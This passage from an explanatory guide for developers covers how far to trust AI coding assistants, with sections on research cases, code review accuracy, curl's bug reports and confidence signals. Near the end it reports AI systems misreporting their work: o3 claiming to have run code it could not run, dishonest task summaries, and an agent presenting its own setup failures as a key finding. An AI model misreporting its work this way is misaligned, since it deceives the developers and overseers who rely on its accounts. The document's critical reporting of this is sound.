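A more famous problem, which had gone unsolved for decades, concerned a set of elliptic curves that NIST, the US standards institute, published in 2000 for digital signatures. Each curve is an equation with a few fixed numbers, and for many of them one of those numbers comes from a 20-byte value called a seed. Anyone can confirm that a seed gives the published curve by putting it through a hash function, which scrambles data in a way that nobody can practically reverse. But the National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied the seeds without saying where they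 came from, and some people suspected that it had tried many until one produced a curve with a secret weakness. The answer mattered because, as Valsorda noted when offering a bounty for it in 2023, these curves protect much of the web.

The best clue was a recollection, recounted in Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), that NSA employee Jerry Solinas had reportedly made the seeds by hashing a joke, something like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". Human searchers therefore looked for the phrase.

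*Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* (Faridi, 2026) reports that in October 2026 an Anthropic employee asked an internal research version of Claude where the seeds came from, without mentioning the theory that they were derived from phrases. In under half an hour, Claude worked out that the NSA had produced them with an ordinary random number generator started from the computer's clock, so no phrase could have matched. Leaving out the theory may have helped, but showing that would take a second run that included it.

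In *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, Valsorda (2026) describes checking the answer with a short program. The program starts the `drand48` generator with a time in seconds and produces bytes one at a time. It treats each group of 20 bytes as a possible seed and rejects those that don't give a valid curve. With the time set to 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997, the 1,842nd group is the seed of P-256, one of the most widely used curves. Other times in 1997 and 1998 give the other seeds.

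Valsorda's program reproduces ten seeds, which would be practically impossible by coincidence. Two years contain about 63 million seconds, and trying 7,000 groups for each second gives about 4 × 10^11 candidates. There are about 1.5 × 10^48 possible 20-byte values, so a wrong method would have roughly a 3 in 10^37 chance of producing a particular seed.

The same program finds 21 seeds that meet all the known conditions, but 11 of these never appeared in a standard. Valsorda and the Anthropic team tried several explanations for their absence, but none fit. The discovery still makes a deliberate weakness very unlikely. By Valsorda's generous estimate, someone free to choose the time and pick among the resulting curves would have had about 2^30 options, too few to aim for a small hidden class of weak curves.

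The half-hour covers only Claude's work. Valsorda credits ten people at Anthropic with the solution, including Steve Weis, who had already written a history of the seeds. A developer without that background might not have known what to ask or how to recognize the answer.

### Longer searches

Other first-hand reports describe more human involvement. One is the security firm Bishop Fox's *Cracking Firmware with Claude*, subtitled "Senior-Level Skill, Junior-Level Autonomy". The firm gave Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.5, an encrypted software image from a SonicWall network device, a decrypted copy of its files, and a one-line instruction to decrypt the image. With occasional help, the model traced the decryption code, found that the device kept the key in a password vault, and rebuilt the vault's master key from pieces stored on the device. The decrypted files also offer an obvious way to check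 the result.

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* reported two results in cryptanalysis, the study of how to break codes. One is an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed signature scheme. The other is a new attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data. Neither affects systems in use. *Some notes about Anthropic’s new results* (2026) reports that the HAWK attack comes with code that runs in a few hours against a weakened version of the scheme, which its designers had published as a challenge. The attack extended well-known tools and needed no fundamentally new mathematics. An assistant's wide reading may help most with hard problems of this sort.

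The AES work took Claude Mythos Preview 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing at Anthropic's prices. People contributed mainly by keeping the model from giving up or settling for something easy. Willison (2026) quotes some of their prompts, including "we are not looking for low hanging fruit". Few engineering teams would spend that much on one question, but it takes almost no effort to remind an assistant of the standard you want.

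### When models do a researcher's job

The research group Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work, much of which involves deciding what a good result would look like. In its *How close is AI to taking my job*, from early 2026, the researcher Anson Ho tried the best agents of the time on real work tasks. According to gu-log's *An Epoch AI Researcher Tested It* (2026), the agents failed all three tasks, which were 30 to 60 minutes long.

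By October Epoch had expanded this into a test of six models on 11 tasks, including designing graphics, building data tools and planning research. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) explains that each model received a workspace, a Google account and about the same background as a new employee, and had one attempt at each task with no human help. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the top two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the requirements that Epoch sets for its staff. It adds that a manager would have rejected or revised all of these results if an employee had submitted them.

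Newer models did no better on the stricter employee standard. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that in November none of six models met it on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a reason not to let an assistant judge its own solution when the goal is vague.

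In the October round, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. A developer could make the same mistake when measuring a server's speed, by setting the test's timeout too short and concluding that the server was failing.

Parts of the Epoch tests carry over to engineering. Investigating a slow system, choosing between two designs and explaining an outage all involve planning measurements and deciding which results matter. Other parts carry over less well, because engineers aren't usually judged on graphic design or a research group's house style, and they often have tests that an agent can run. In Epoch's tests, the models also did better on coding and data analysis than on open-ended work. A developer can correct an assistant along the way,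 so the scores are a better guide to handing over a whole task than to working through it together.

However, a model can fail at a problem even when it has a clear measure of success. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to invent a way of training models that would match a recent human invention the agents had never seen. The agents could measure how well each idea worked, and they used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. Their best result achieved 15% of the human method's improvement. Even when ideas are easy to check, the model still has to come up with a good one, and in this case every trial was expensive.

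### What experience reports can and can't show

Valsorda's first report shows that a 2025 model could find a subtle bug in new cryptographic code, and the seeds show that a 2026 model could answer a question that people had failed to answer for decades. Both successes are well documented, but single cases don't show how often an assistant would succeed on similar problems.

Three successes in three attempts are consistent with a wide range of success rates. If a model found only 37% of such bugs, it would still find three out of three about 5% of the time. Valsorda's bugs also all came from one person's implementation of one algorithm, with excellent test data, so we can infer little from them about how a model would handle a fault in a compiler or a slow database, where the symptoms may be harder to reproduce.

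Engineers are also less likely to report failures publicly than successes. Suppose 1,000 engineers take a hard problem to an assistant and 100 of them get a useful answer. If 20% of the successful engineers write about it but only 1% of the others do, readers will find 20 reports of success and 9 of failure. About 69% of the published reports would be favourable, although only 10% of the attempts worked.

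The writer's interests matter too. Anthropic sells Claude and chooses which of its results to announce. Bishop Fox sells security testing. Valsorda disclosed that Anthropic had provided a few months of Claude's most expensive subscription for free, with no request to write about it. Valsorda's account is more informative than most because it includes the prompts, the wrong turns and the discarded code. The customer testimonials that companies publish with a new model are among the least informative. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, observes that those for Claude Fable 5.2 were "still AI-written".

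Unfavourable reports have biases too. A striking failure attracts readers, and the model that failed may be out of date by the time they hear of it. Even Epoch's careful test leaves out some successes. Hong and colleagues removed a task of making basic charts because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that work. If a test drops tasks once models can do them well, its scores will stay low even as models do more of the job.

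Estimating how often models succeed requires counting every attempt at a fixed set of problems. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) tested models on difficult professional tasks in fields such as software engineering, chip design and finance, and the best model scored 12%. That score counts the failures that success stories leave out, but it is no more typical of everyday work than they are, because the test was built to be hard for the leading models.

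### A procedure for hard problems

It helps to begin with what a solution must and must not do. For the job queue, the constraints might be the database version, a ban on adding new services and a rule that no job may be lost if a program crashes. Without that last constraint, an assistant might suggest deleting each job from the queue as soon as a program takes it. This could stop the duplicates, but a crash would then lose the job.

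Engineers should first turn a vague goal into a measurable one. "Make checkout faster" could become "95% of checkout requests must finish within 300 milliseconds when 200 arrive per second." An assistant can suggest measures, but the team has to choose one, because the choice depends on what its customers need.

Then ask for a test before asking for a solution:

> Two workers process the same job about once in 1,000 jobs. We use PostgreSQL 17 and can't add another service. No job may be lost if a worker crashes. The code is below. Don't fix it yet. First write a test that makes the duplicate happen every time, by pausing one worker after it has read a job but before it has marked the job as taken. Show me the test failing on the current code.

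This makes the problem easier to check. The duplicate was rare because it needed unlucky timing. The test creates that timing on purpose, so a developer can run it in seconds instead of waiting for 3,000 jobs. The test covers only one cause, so a long run with many workers is still worthwhile before release. If the assistant can't produce a test that fails, its explanation of the fault may be wrong.

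It helps to keep a record of the failed attempts outside the chat, with each change, its test result and the reason for rejecting it. The engineer can then put the test results into a fresh chat. Valsorda opened a fresh chat for the third bug because he expected the discussion of the wrong constants to do more harm than good. The record also shows how many attempts a success took, which published reports often leave out.

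Finally, it helps to set a time limit before starting, and to count your own time separately from the assistant's. Valsorda read email while Claude Code worked, so a failed attempt would have taken little more of his time than writing the prompt. Reading and testing wrong suggestions uses your own time, and it can turn into the hallucination loop seen in the debugging experiment. For an agent that runs for hours, it also helps to set a spending limit. If you reach the limit without a solution, a test that reproduces the problem is still useful to the engineer who takes over.

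## Asking for a code review or a security verdict

When a developer asks for a code review, the assistant judges existing code and often produces nothing new to run. It can raise a false alarm or miss a real fault. It can also flag faulty code for the wrong reason, which is harder to notice because the verdict is right.

### Why most alarms can be false

Precision is the share of a reviewer's alarms that point to real faults. Recall is the share of real faults that the reviewer flags. Suppose a project has 1,000 functions, 20 of them faulty, and an assistant flags 80% of the faulty functions and 5% of the sound ones:

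| | Faulty | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 49 | 65 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 931 | 935 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Recall is 80%, but precision is only about 25% (16 of 65 alarms are correct) because sound functions outnumber faulty ones by 49 to 1.

The share of functions that are faulty to begin with is the base rate. If 200 of the 1,000 functions were faulty, the same assistant would raise 160 true alarms and 40 false ones, and its precision would be 80%. In general,

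precision = b × r / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

where *b* is the base rate, *r* is recall and *f* is the share of sound functions that the assistant flags. Many security benchmarks contain equal numbers of faulty and sound functions, so the precision measured on them will usually be too high for a mature project.

A review with 25% precision can still be worthwhile, since reading the 65 flagged functions to find 16 faulty ones is much quicker than reading all 1,000. But the assistant missed four faulty functions among the 935 it didn't flag, so an unflagged function may still be faulty.

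### Review comments that don't match the code

The software company Atlassian has an assistant that comments on its engineers' pull requests. In *HalluJudge*, Tantithamthavorn, Lin and colleagues (2026) checked 143 of these comments, which Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and Qwen3-Coder had written on 97 pull requests, and found that 32 (22%) didn't match the code change. Their example is a warning about SQL injection, an attack in which a user's input becomes part of a database command. The Java change it was written for only makes the program look up a user in the background and contains no database command.

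The researchers counted a comment as hallucinated if the changed lines didn't support every claim in it. The 22% may therefore include comments that were true of the project as a whole, but whose evidence was in a file that the change didn't touch.

They then tested whether another model could filter out the bad comments. The best setup used Gemini 3, which had to argue both that the comment matched the change and that it didn't before deciding. It scored 0.85 for precision, recall and F1. F1 combines the other two:

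F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is low if either precision or recall is low. In the 1,000-function example, it would be 0.38 despite the 80% recall. For HalluJudge, recall should be the share of the 32 mismatched comments that the filter caught, but no whole number out of 32 gives the published 0.85. The published scores are probably averages that include how well the filter recognized the 111 sound comments, so it may have caught fewer than 85% of the mismatched ones.

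The study also reports 67% agreement with developers' preferences, based on 557 other comments that developers had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. This figure is the average of consistency (the share of comments the filter passed that had a thumbs-up) and coverage (the share of thumbs-up comments that the filter passed). Across all the setups, consistency was 67–72% and coverage 53–65%.

These results are weaker than they sound. Developers gave a thumbs-up to 370 of the 557 comments, or 66%, so a filter that passed every comment would have 66% consistency and 100% coverage, for an average of 83%. The tested filters would have hidden at least 35% of the comments developers liked. A thumbs-up doesn't prove a comment is correct, but a team should check what such a filter removes before relying on it.

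### The right verdict for the wrong reason

This C code, adapted from an example by Hu, Ahir and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning*, removes an entry from a cache:

```c
cache_remove(cache, key);   /* removes entry e */
if (--e->refs == 0) {
    free(e->name);
    free(e);
    audit_log("evicted %d: %s", key, e->name);
}
```

The last call reads `e->name` after the program has freed that memory. This fault is called a use-after-free, and attackers can sometimes exploit it. A model correctly reported a use-after-free but attributed it to the wrong lines. It relied on the out-of-date comment on the first line and wrongly concluded that `cache_remove` frees `e`, which would make the second line the fault. `cache_remove` only deletes the key from an index. A developer who acted on this explanation could reorder the first two lines and leave the real fault in place.

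Hu and colleagues had two security experts read four models' explanations for 64 pairs of functions. In each pair, one function had a use-after-free and the other was the fixed version. The models' verdicts were right 46–60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models named the correct type of fault in only 3–16% of the vulnerable functions. Claude Sonnet 5 cited outside knowledge, such as a published vulnerability, in 44% of its answers, and 61% of those claims were wrong. The abstract puts correct verdicts with fabricated or unverifiable claims at about 60%, but the published breakdown doesn't support that figure.

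To check reasoning on a larger scale, the researchers had six models fill in a structured record of which memory the code allocates, frees and uses, and in what order. A program then compared each record with the code and looked for contradictions. Errors were about as common in records with right verdicts as in those with wrong ones. For instance, the verdict conflicted with the rest of the record in 64% of cases when it was right and 59% when it was wrong. Some of these conflicts may be slips in filling out a long record, but a correct verdict wasn't good evidence of correct reasoning.

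Asking a second model to check the explanation didn't solve the problem. When older models such as GPT-4.1 judged ordinary written explanations as a whole, they missed 87% of the cases in which the program had found an error in the record. This figure is only a rough measure because it assumes the program was right and compares a free-form explanation with a structured record. With a detailed checklist, the same judges flagged far more errors, and in some categories nearly everything.

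Agreement among models wasn't reliable either. Of 1,468 functions that all six models judged, they unanimously flagged 103 sound ones and unanimously missed 37 vulnerable ones. The models often made the same mistakes on the vulnerable and fixed versions of a function. A developer can test for this by applying the proposed fix and asking for another review in a fresh chat. If the assistant reports the same problem, either the fix or the explanation is probably wrong.

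### Models trust reassurance more than warnings

Some review tools run a static analyser first and give its findings to the model. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) tested what happens when those findings are false, collecting 16,572 verdicts from 11 model configurations on 916 pairs of vulnerable and fixed C and C++ functions.

Some vulnerable functions came with a false note that the missing safety check was present. One such note cited line 12 as the check that an index isn't negative, but line 12 was just `return -1;`. Some fixed functions came with a false note that a check was missing. The researchers compared the models' verdicts with these false notes to their verdicts with true notes about the same operations.

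With false assurances, DeepSeek's `deepseek-chat` detected 64% of the vulnerable functions, down from 75%. Detection fell by 13 to 19 points for four of the seven models that the researchers added to confirm the effect. False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy for any of the 11 configurations. For `deepseek-chat`, they raised the share of fixed functions it correctly judged safe from 67% to 79%, because it looked for the supposedly missing check and found it.

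The models could often have spotted the false assurances. While reviewing the code, `deepseek-chat` disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances. When the researchers asked it in a separate call to verify each claim, it refuted 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances. It missed false assurances during the review mainly because it didn't check them.

Rewording the review prompt did not reliably help. Presenting the assurances as claims to verify raised detection from 64% to 82% on the first set of functions, but only from 38% to 45% on new ones, which could be chance. A separate call to check the claims against the code worked better. Showing `deepseek-chat` which claims the code contradicted raised detection from 54% to 66% on unseen functions, without reducing its accuracy when the notes were true. The gain for a second model, Alibaba's `qwen-plus`,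 was half as large and not statistically significant.

Liu and Gao wrote the false notes themselves and gave the models each function in isolation, so the effect may be larger or smaller in a real project. But a developer can easily create the same situation by writing "the input is already validated" in a request. It is safer to leave that claim out, or to include the validation code and ask whether it works. True notes from the analyser raised accuracy by only about two points, so a developer loses little by leaving out the reassurance.

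### Vulnerability reports to curl

curl is a free program and library for transferring data over the internet, and it is part of most phones, cars and servers. From 2019 the project ran a bug bounty, paying people who reported security vulnerabilities. By July 2025 it had paid more than $90,000 for 81 genuine ones. But in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, estimated that about 20% of that year's reports were AI "slop" and that only about 5% of all reports had proved genuine.

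The false reports were long and looked plausible. The outline of a talk by Stenberg, *Don't Insert Crazy! On cURL and AI Slop*, mentions invented vulnerabilities, made-up function names and warnings about common C functions such as `strcpy`, which copies text without checking that it fits. This is a fault only if the text can be too long. The maintainers had to investigate every claim by hand. According to LWN, a news site about open-source software, Stenberg tried making reporters declare their use of AI, banning offenders and shaming them publicly. None of this stopped the false reports, and the project ended the bounty in January 2026.

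Within a few months the reports sent to curl had become much better, though most people were still using AI to write them. daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos*, a summary of a post by Stenberg, says 15–16% of the reports were confirmed as vulnerabilities. In *The pressure* (2026), Stenberg wrote that curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the rate in 2024. Around the same time, *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* credited AI scanning tools with 200 to 300 bug fixes over the previous eight to ten months.

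Stenberg's posts and weekly emails, including those of 11 April and 12 June 2026, give the results of several batches:

| Date (2026) | Where the findings came from | Reported | Confirmed vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | One week of outside reports | 7 | 1 |
| May | A scan with Anthropic's Mythos model | 5 | 1 |
| June | A security engineer from Trail of Bits, working with OpenAI | 22 issues of varying severity | 1 at the time of writing |
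| November | Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service for open-source projects | 45 | 5 |

The Mythos report listed all five of its findings as "confirmed", but the curl team judged only one to be a vulnerability, and a low-severity one. Three of the others described behaviour that curl's documentation already explained, and the fourth was an ordinary bug. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos was mainly marketing, but he maintained that AI tools find far more faults than older analysers.

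Precision in the November batch depended heavily on what counted as a correct alarm. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg reports that of the 45 findings, five were vulnerabilities, 36 were ordinary bugs, three weren't bugs, and one was completely wrong. The fix proposed for that last finding would have introduced the vulnerability it was meant to remove. Precision was therefore 11% counting only vulnerabilities and 91% counting ordinary bugs as well.

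By late 2026 the maintainers had more real findings than they could comfortably handle. They stopped taking vulnerability reports for all of July to recover, as Stenberg explained in August. The October release fixed 22 vulnerabilities, including a rare high-severity one that an Anthropic researcher had found with OSS Scanner. By November the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, as many as the bounty had produced between 2019 and July 2025. But Stenberg was considering leaving the OSS Scanner programme if it kept producing such minor findings.

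People used AI for both the good reports and the bad ones, so its use doesn't show whether a report is good. The worst reports relied on code that didn't exist or on a general warning about C, and the people who sent them hadn't checked. The better ones pointed to real code and came with evidence. The Mythos scan rechecked each finding against the source, and the OSS Scanner findings came with programs that reproduced the problem. The better reports' mistakes were mostly about whether odd behavior in the code was a security risk, which depends on what the documentation promises and how people use the software.

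It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from better models, because the project stopped paying for reports shortly before their quality rose. That probably discouraged people who were sending in unchecked answers for money.

### Developers' confidence in their own code

The best-known evidence on developers' own security judgements comes from a study of an early assistant, OpenAI's Codex. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022), 47 people, mostly students, attempted five short programming tasks involving security. Researchers randomly assigned 33 of them to work with Codex and 14 to work without it. Everyone could search the web.

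The Codex group wrote fully secure solutions less often on four of the five tasks. For encrypting text, 21% of solutions written with Codex were fully secure, compared with 43% of those written without it. For opening files only inside one folder, the figures were 12% and 29%. On a database task, 36% of the Codex group left their code open to SQL injection, compared with 7% of the others. Results on the fifth task, in C, were mixed.

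On every task, the Codex group rated their solutions as more secure on average. The people who trusted Codex most tended to have the least secure code. On the file task, people with insecure solutions rated their trust in Codex at 4.0 on average, compared with 1.5 for those with secure solutions, although only about four people had secure solutions.

The file task shows how this can happen. Codex often produced a check like this one:

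```python
def open_safe(path):
    if not path.startswith("/safedir"):
        return None
    return open(path)
```

The function opens `/safedir/notes.txt` and refuses `/etc/passwd`, so simple tests pass. But it also accepts `/safedir/../etc/passwd`, where `..` means the parent folder, and opens the file it was supposed to protect. Some participants tested their code, but only to see whether it worked.

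The evidence is weaker than the paper's reputation suggests. After Perry and colleagues controlled for experience and corrected for testing several tasks, the security difference was not statistically significant on any single task and narrowly missed significance across all five. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024) cites another experiment, on C code, in which people using an assistant introduced only about 10% more security bugs. It also cites a 2023 replication that found insecure code in 27% of an assistant's suggestions, down from 37%.

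The 2022 rates of insecure code are out of date because current models write much better code than Codex did. Nobody appears to have repeated the confidence measurements with the assistants of 2025 or 2026, so it is unclear whether developers still overestimate the security of code written with an assistant.

### How to ask for a review

"Is this code secure?" leaves the assistant to decide what the code should protect and from whom. The curl team rejected many findings because the tools had got exactly this wrong. A useful request describes what must not happen and which inputs an attacker controls, and includes the relevant documentation and calling code. For the file function, it could be:

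> Users of our website choose `path`. They must never be able to read a file outside `/safedir`, and they can create symbolic links inside it. Can they get around the check in the function below? For each problem, give a path that triggers it, the file that would open, and the line at fault. If you think an attack is impossible, quote the line that prevents it. List ordinary bugs separately.

If an assistant warns that a function can open files outside its intended folder, a developer can test the warning by running the function with the path the assistant suggested, preferably on a test machine with a harmless file as the target. If that file opens, the fault is real. If it doesn't, the developer can ask which step of the explanation failed before spending more time on the warning.

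An assistant's assurance that code is safe needs a separate check. The developer can paste the code and each claimed protection into a new chat and ask whether the quoted line prevents the attack. In this case, an answer that cited the `startswith` line as protection against `..` would be wrong, and a single call with `/safedir/../etc/passwd` would prove it.

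## What an answer's stated confidence tells you

Testing an answer takes longer than reading it, so developers look for signs of whether it is right, such as a confident tone, a caveat, a percentage or the same answer on a second try. Tone is a poor guide, since thorough-looking explanations misled programmers in the Purdue experiment and GPT-4.1 wrote just as clearly about code it hadn't seen. The other signs are somewhat more informative, but mostly when they indicate doubt.

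### Calibration and what it leaves out

An assistant's confidence is well calibrated if it matches how often the answers are right, so that 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are correct. The usual measure is expected calibration error. Researchers sort the answers into groups by confidence, find the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and add up the gaps, weighting each by the group's share of all answers:

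expected calibration error = sum of (group's share of answers) × |accuracy − confidence|

Suppose an assistant answers 100 questions and attaches one of two figures to each answer:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 45 | 75% | 0.15 |
| 60% | 40 | 24 | 60% | 0 |

The error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09. A perfect score is 0.

Stated confidence can have a low calibration error without helping a developer find the wrong answers. The assistant got 69 of the 100 questions right. If it had written "69%" under every answer, its calibration error would have been 0, but a developer could not have used those figures to decide which answers to check.

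Researchers therefore use a second measure, AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting a tie as half. Confidence assigned at random gives an AUC of 0.5, and an AUC of 1 means that every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one. In the example the AUC is only 0.58, and relabelling the 90% answers as 75% would remove the calibration error without changing it. AUC is more useful than calibration error to a developer deciding whether to trust a particular answer.

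### Stated percentages

A confidence percentage in an assistant's answer is generated text, like the rest of the answer. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that a model has learned how people express confidence, but not how often they are right when they do.

Measurements on code support this view, at least for cheaper models. For *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code*, Siddiq, Rahman and Santos (2026) had three models write 36,000 pieces of Python for 100 security-related tasks. In a separate request, they asked each model for the probability that its code was secure, then ran functional tests and attacks on the code.

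| Model | Secure code | Calibration error | Insecure code rated 80% or higher, as a share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 12–15% | 0.46 | 33.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 16–17% | 0.25 | 17.5% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 5–7% | 0.41 | 38.3% |

Almost all of the error was overconfidence. Judging from the published figures, GPT-4o-mini rated its code 60% likely to be secure on average, but only about 14% of it was.

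Part of that gap comes from the wording of the question. The researchers told the models to assume that the code passed its functional tests but counted any code that failed those tests as insecure, so a model could judge the security correctly and still look overconfident. When they asked whether the code worked, that mismatch disappeared, but the calibration errors were larger, at about 0.57 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.43 for Gemini and 0.77 for Qwen.

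The models also did badly on real projects. Siddiq and colleagues asked them to fix known vulnerabilities in existing repositories, and 70–83% of all the patches were insecure but came with a stated confidence of at least 80%. A team that skipped review for patches rated 80% or higher would have let through at least 70% of each model's insecure patches.

GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash are well behind today's leading assistants, so these gaps may be much smaller now. Training can also narrow them. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), which isn't about code, describes a training method that reduced calibration error from 0.18 to 0.10 on questions like those in its training set. That result used confidence figures averaged over several matching answers. On unfamiliar questions the error fell from 0.31 to 0.18, about the same as the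 untrained model's error on familiar ones. Developers often use an assistant because they don't know a library, and the model's training may not have covered that library well either.

### Token probabilities

A model also computes a probability for every token it writes. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that this is the only confidence signal a model produces without being asked for one. Chat products don't normally display it, though some companies provide it to programmers who call the model directly.

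Token probabilities measure how predictable the text is, not whether the program works. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Rathnasuriya and Yang, 2026) describes two solutions that CodeLlama wrote for the same task. The correct one compares every pair of items in a list and the faulty one compares only neighbours, but their average token probabilities were similar. If the task were to find two numbers less than 0.5 apart, the faulty version would miss 1.0 and 1.1 in `[1.0, 5.0, 1.1]`, even though each of its lines is ordinary Python.

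In the security study, token probabilities had a calibration error of about 0.80 for both GPT-4o-mini and Gemini, far worse than stated percentages. The error was this large because both models gave nearly all the code a high probability, and little of it was secure.

Rathnasuriya and Yang also tested whether any such signal could separate passing programs from failing ones. They computed 17 scores for four small open models on two sets of Python problems. Some scores used token probabilities, others measured disagreement among up to ten attempts, and others came from a language model that judged the code without running it. The best score for each combination of model and problem set had an AUC between 0.60 and 0.70, and which score was best varied across combinations.

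Keeping only the programs with the highest confidence scores didn't consistently raise accuracy, and sometimes lowered it. Recalibrating the scores brought them closer to the true success rate on average, but they were then little more informative than giving every answer the same score of 69%.

A model may contain better information about its uncertainty than appears in its answers. In *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation*, Klassert (2026) trained small classifiers on the numbers inside open models as the models wrote code. The classifiers reached an AUC of 0.90 in the best setting, but did less well when applied to other kinds of programming task. Someone using a chat window can't see those numbers, so for now this is a tool for the companies that build assistants.

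### The same answer twice

A user can also ask the question again in a fresh chat and see whether the answer changes. Researchers have not settled whether this works better than the alternatives. According to *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026), a 2023 comparison favoured stated confidence over probabilities estimated from repeated samples. One from 2024 favoured token probabilities for less common questions, and another from 2024 favoured agreement between repeated answers over stated confidence. The ranking can also change with the measure researchers use, according to the paper, even when the answers stay the same.

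Checking whether a model gives the same answer twice is a fairly good way to catch wrong answers to short factual questions. When Gemini 3 Pro had to abstain unless its two answers matched, only about a third of its wrong answers on SimpleQA remained.

Comparing answers is harder when they are code. Two programs can look different and do the same thing, or differ by a single character, as `lo < hi` and `lo <= hi` do, and behave differently. A developer therefore has to compare their results on the same inputs rather than their text.

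Siddiq and colleagues report a calibration error near zero for a method they call sampling-based consistency. This is weaker evidence for repeated attempts than it sounds, because they calculated confidence as the share of 20 attempts that passed the tests. A developer who has those tests can run them on the answer instead. The method also gives all 20 attempts the same confidence, so it doesn't help a developer separate the good attempts from the bad.

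Many mistakes also repeat, as Spracklen and colleagues found with invented package names and Nguyen Tung and colleagues with wrong explanations of bugs.

Disagreement between two chats is more useful, because at least one of them must be wrong. Suppose a developer asks how many items `"a,b,,".split(",")` returns in Java, and one chat says 2 while another says 4. Running the code shows that the answer is 2, because Java drops the empty items at the end. The same expression in Python returns 4. Without the second chat, the developer might not have known to check.

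### Caveats and convincing detail

An assistant should at least warn the developer when something looks wrong with a request, but most of the hallucinations that Dasu and colleagues collected came with no warning. In their test of impossible requests, 66% were confident answers without a caveat, and in another 13% the model solved a different problem without saying so. Just under a fifth included a warning that the task might be impossible or the package might not exist, but still gave the code.

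The confident answers often included details that make people stop checking. When asked to rely on a guarantee that Intel processors don't give, gpt-oss 120B made up a quotation from the Intel manual and built a data structure on it. When asked about a compiler option that doesn't exist, it supplied installation commands and a table of symptoms and fixes. Developers can't rely on a quotation until they have found it in the original document.

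Better models hedged more often when they hallucinated. The two oldest models hedged in 4% of their hallucinations, compared with 29% for the three models with the lowest hallucination rates. This trend narrowly missed statistical significance across all 17 models, and the automated labels for hedging and similar behaviour matched human labels only 67% of the time, so the exact shares are uncertain. Dasu and colleagues think models learn to detect a problem before they learn to act on it. The practical danger is that a developer will copy the code block without reading the warning above it.

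Caveats are more useful when they are specific enough to check. "Test this thoroughly before using it in production" could go under any answer. If the assistant writes "This assumes that `created_at` is stored in UTC", the developer can look that up, and the code is wrong if `created_at` is stored in another time zone.

Telling an assistant to admit when it doesn't know doesn't always work. The small models in Rathnasuriya and Yang's study often failed to decline when their code was wrong, even when explicitly invited to. Newer models aren't always more cautious. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, reports that Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than its predecessor on factual questions without a search tool, and gave both more correct and more incorrect answers.

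### "I ran the tests and they pass"

Assistants also make claims about their own work. If a chat assistant that can't run code writes that all 14 tests pass, the claim is false even if the code is correct, because the assistant never ran the tests.

This was a conspicuous problem in early reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. In April 2025 the research lab Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 often claimed to have run code when it had no tool for doing so. In one case it claimed to have used its own MacBook. Halstead and Westover found similar behaviour in o3-mini when they gave it requests such as working out a program's result by following every step exactly. They argue that the model's written reasoning often showed deliberate deception, whereas with models that don't reason in writing it can be unclear whether a false claim is deception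 or hallucination.

Dishonest summaries of coding work have become much rarer in at least one company's models. Digital Applied (2026), summarizing Anthropic's June 2026 system card, gives the rate as 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 4.6% for Claude Fable 5. By September, according to Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 was less likely than earlier models to falsely claim that it had completed a task. Anthropic ran these tests on its own products, and a rate of 4.6% is still about one dishonest summary in 22.

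A summary can also mislead without containing a lie. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026) describes Anthropic's review of 886 sessions in which its staff used Claude Mythos 5. Recurring failures included skipping checks that would have taken almost no effort and presenting guesses as facts. A model that writes "The fix handles empty files" may have inferred this from the code without testing it.

With a coding agent, the developer can compare the agent's summary with the record of commands. The surrounding program writes that record, so it is much better evidence than the model's description. Test output that appears only in the answer's text doesn't prove that any tests ran, because a model can make up a realistic line such as `14 passed in 0.32s`. Which tests ran also matters, because an agent can truthfully report a pass after running only the tests it wrote itself.

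### When the developer is mistaken

Sycophancy is the tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear. It matters in programming because developers often include their own theory of the problem in their question.

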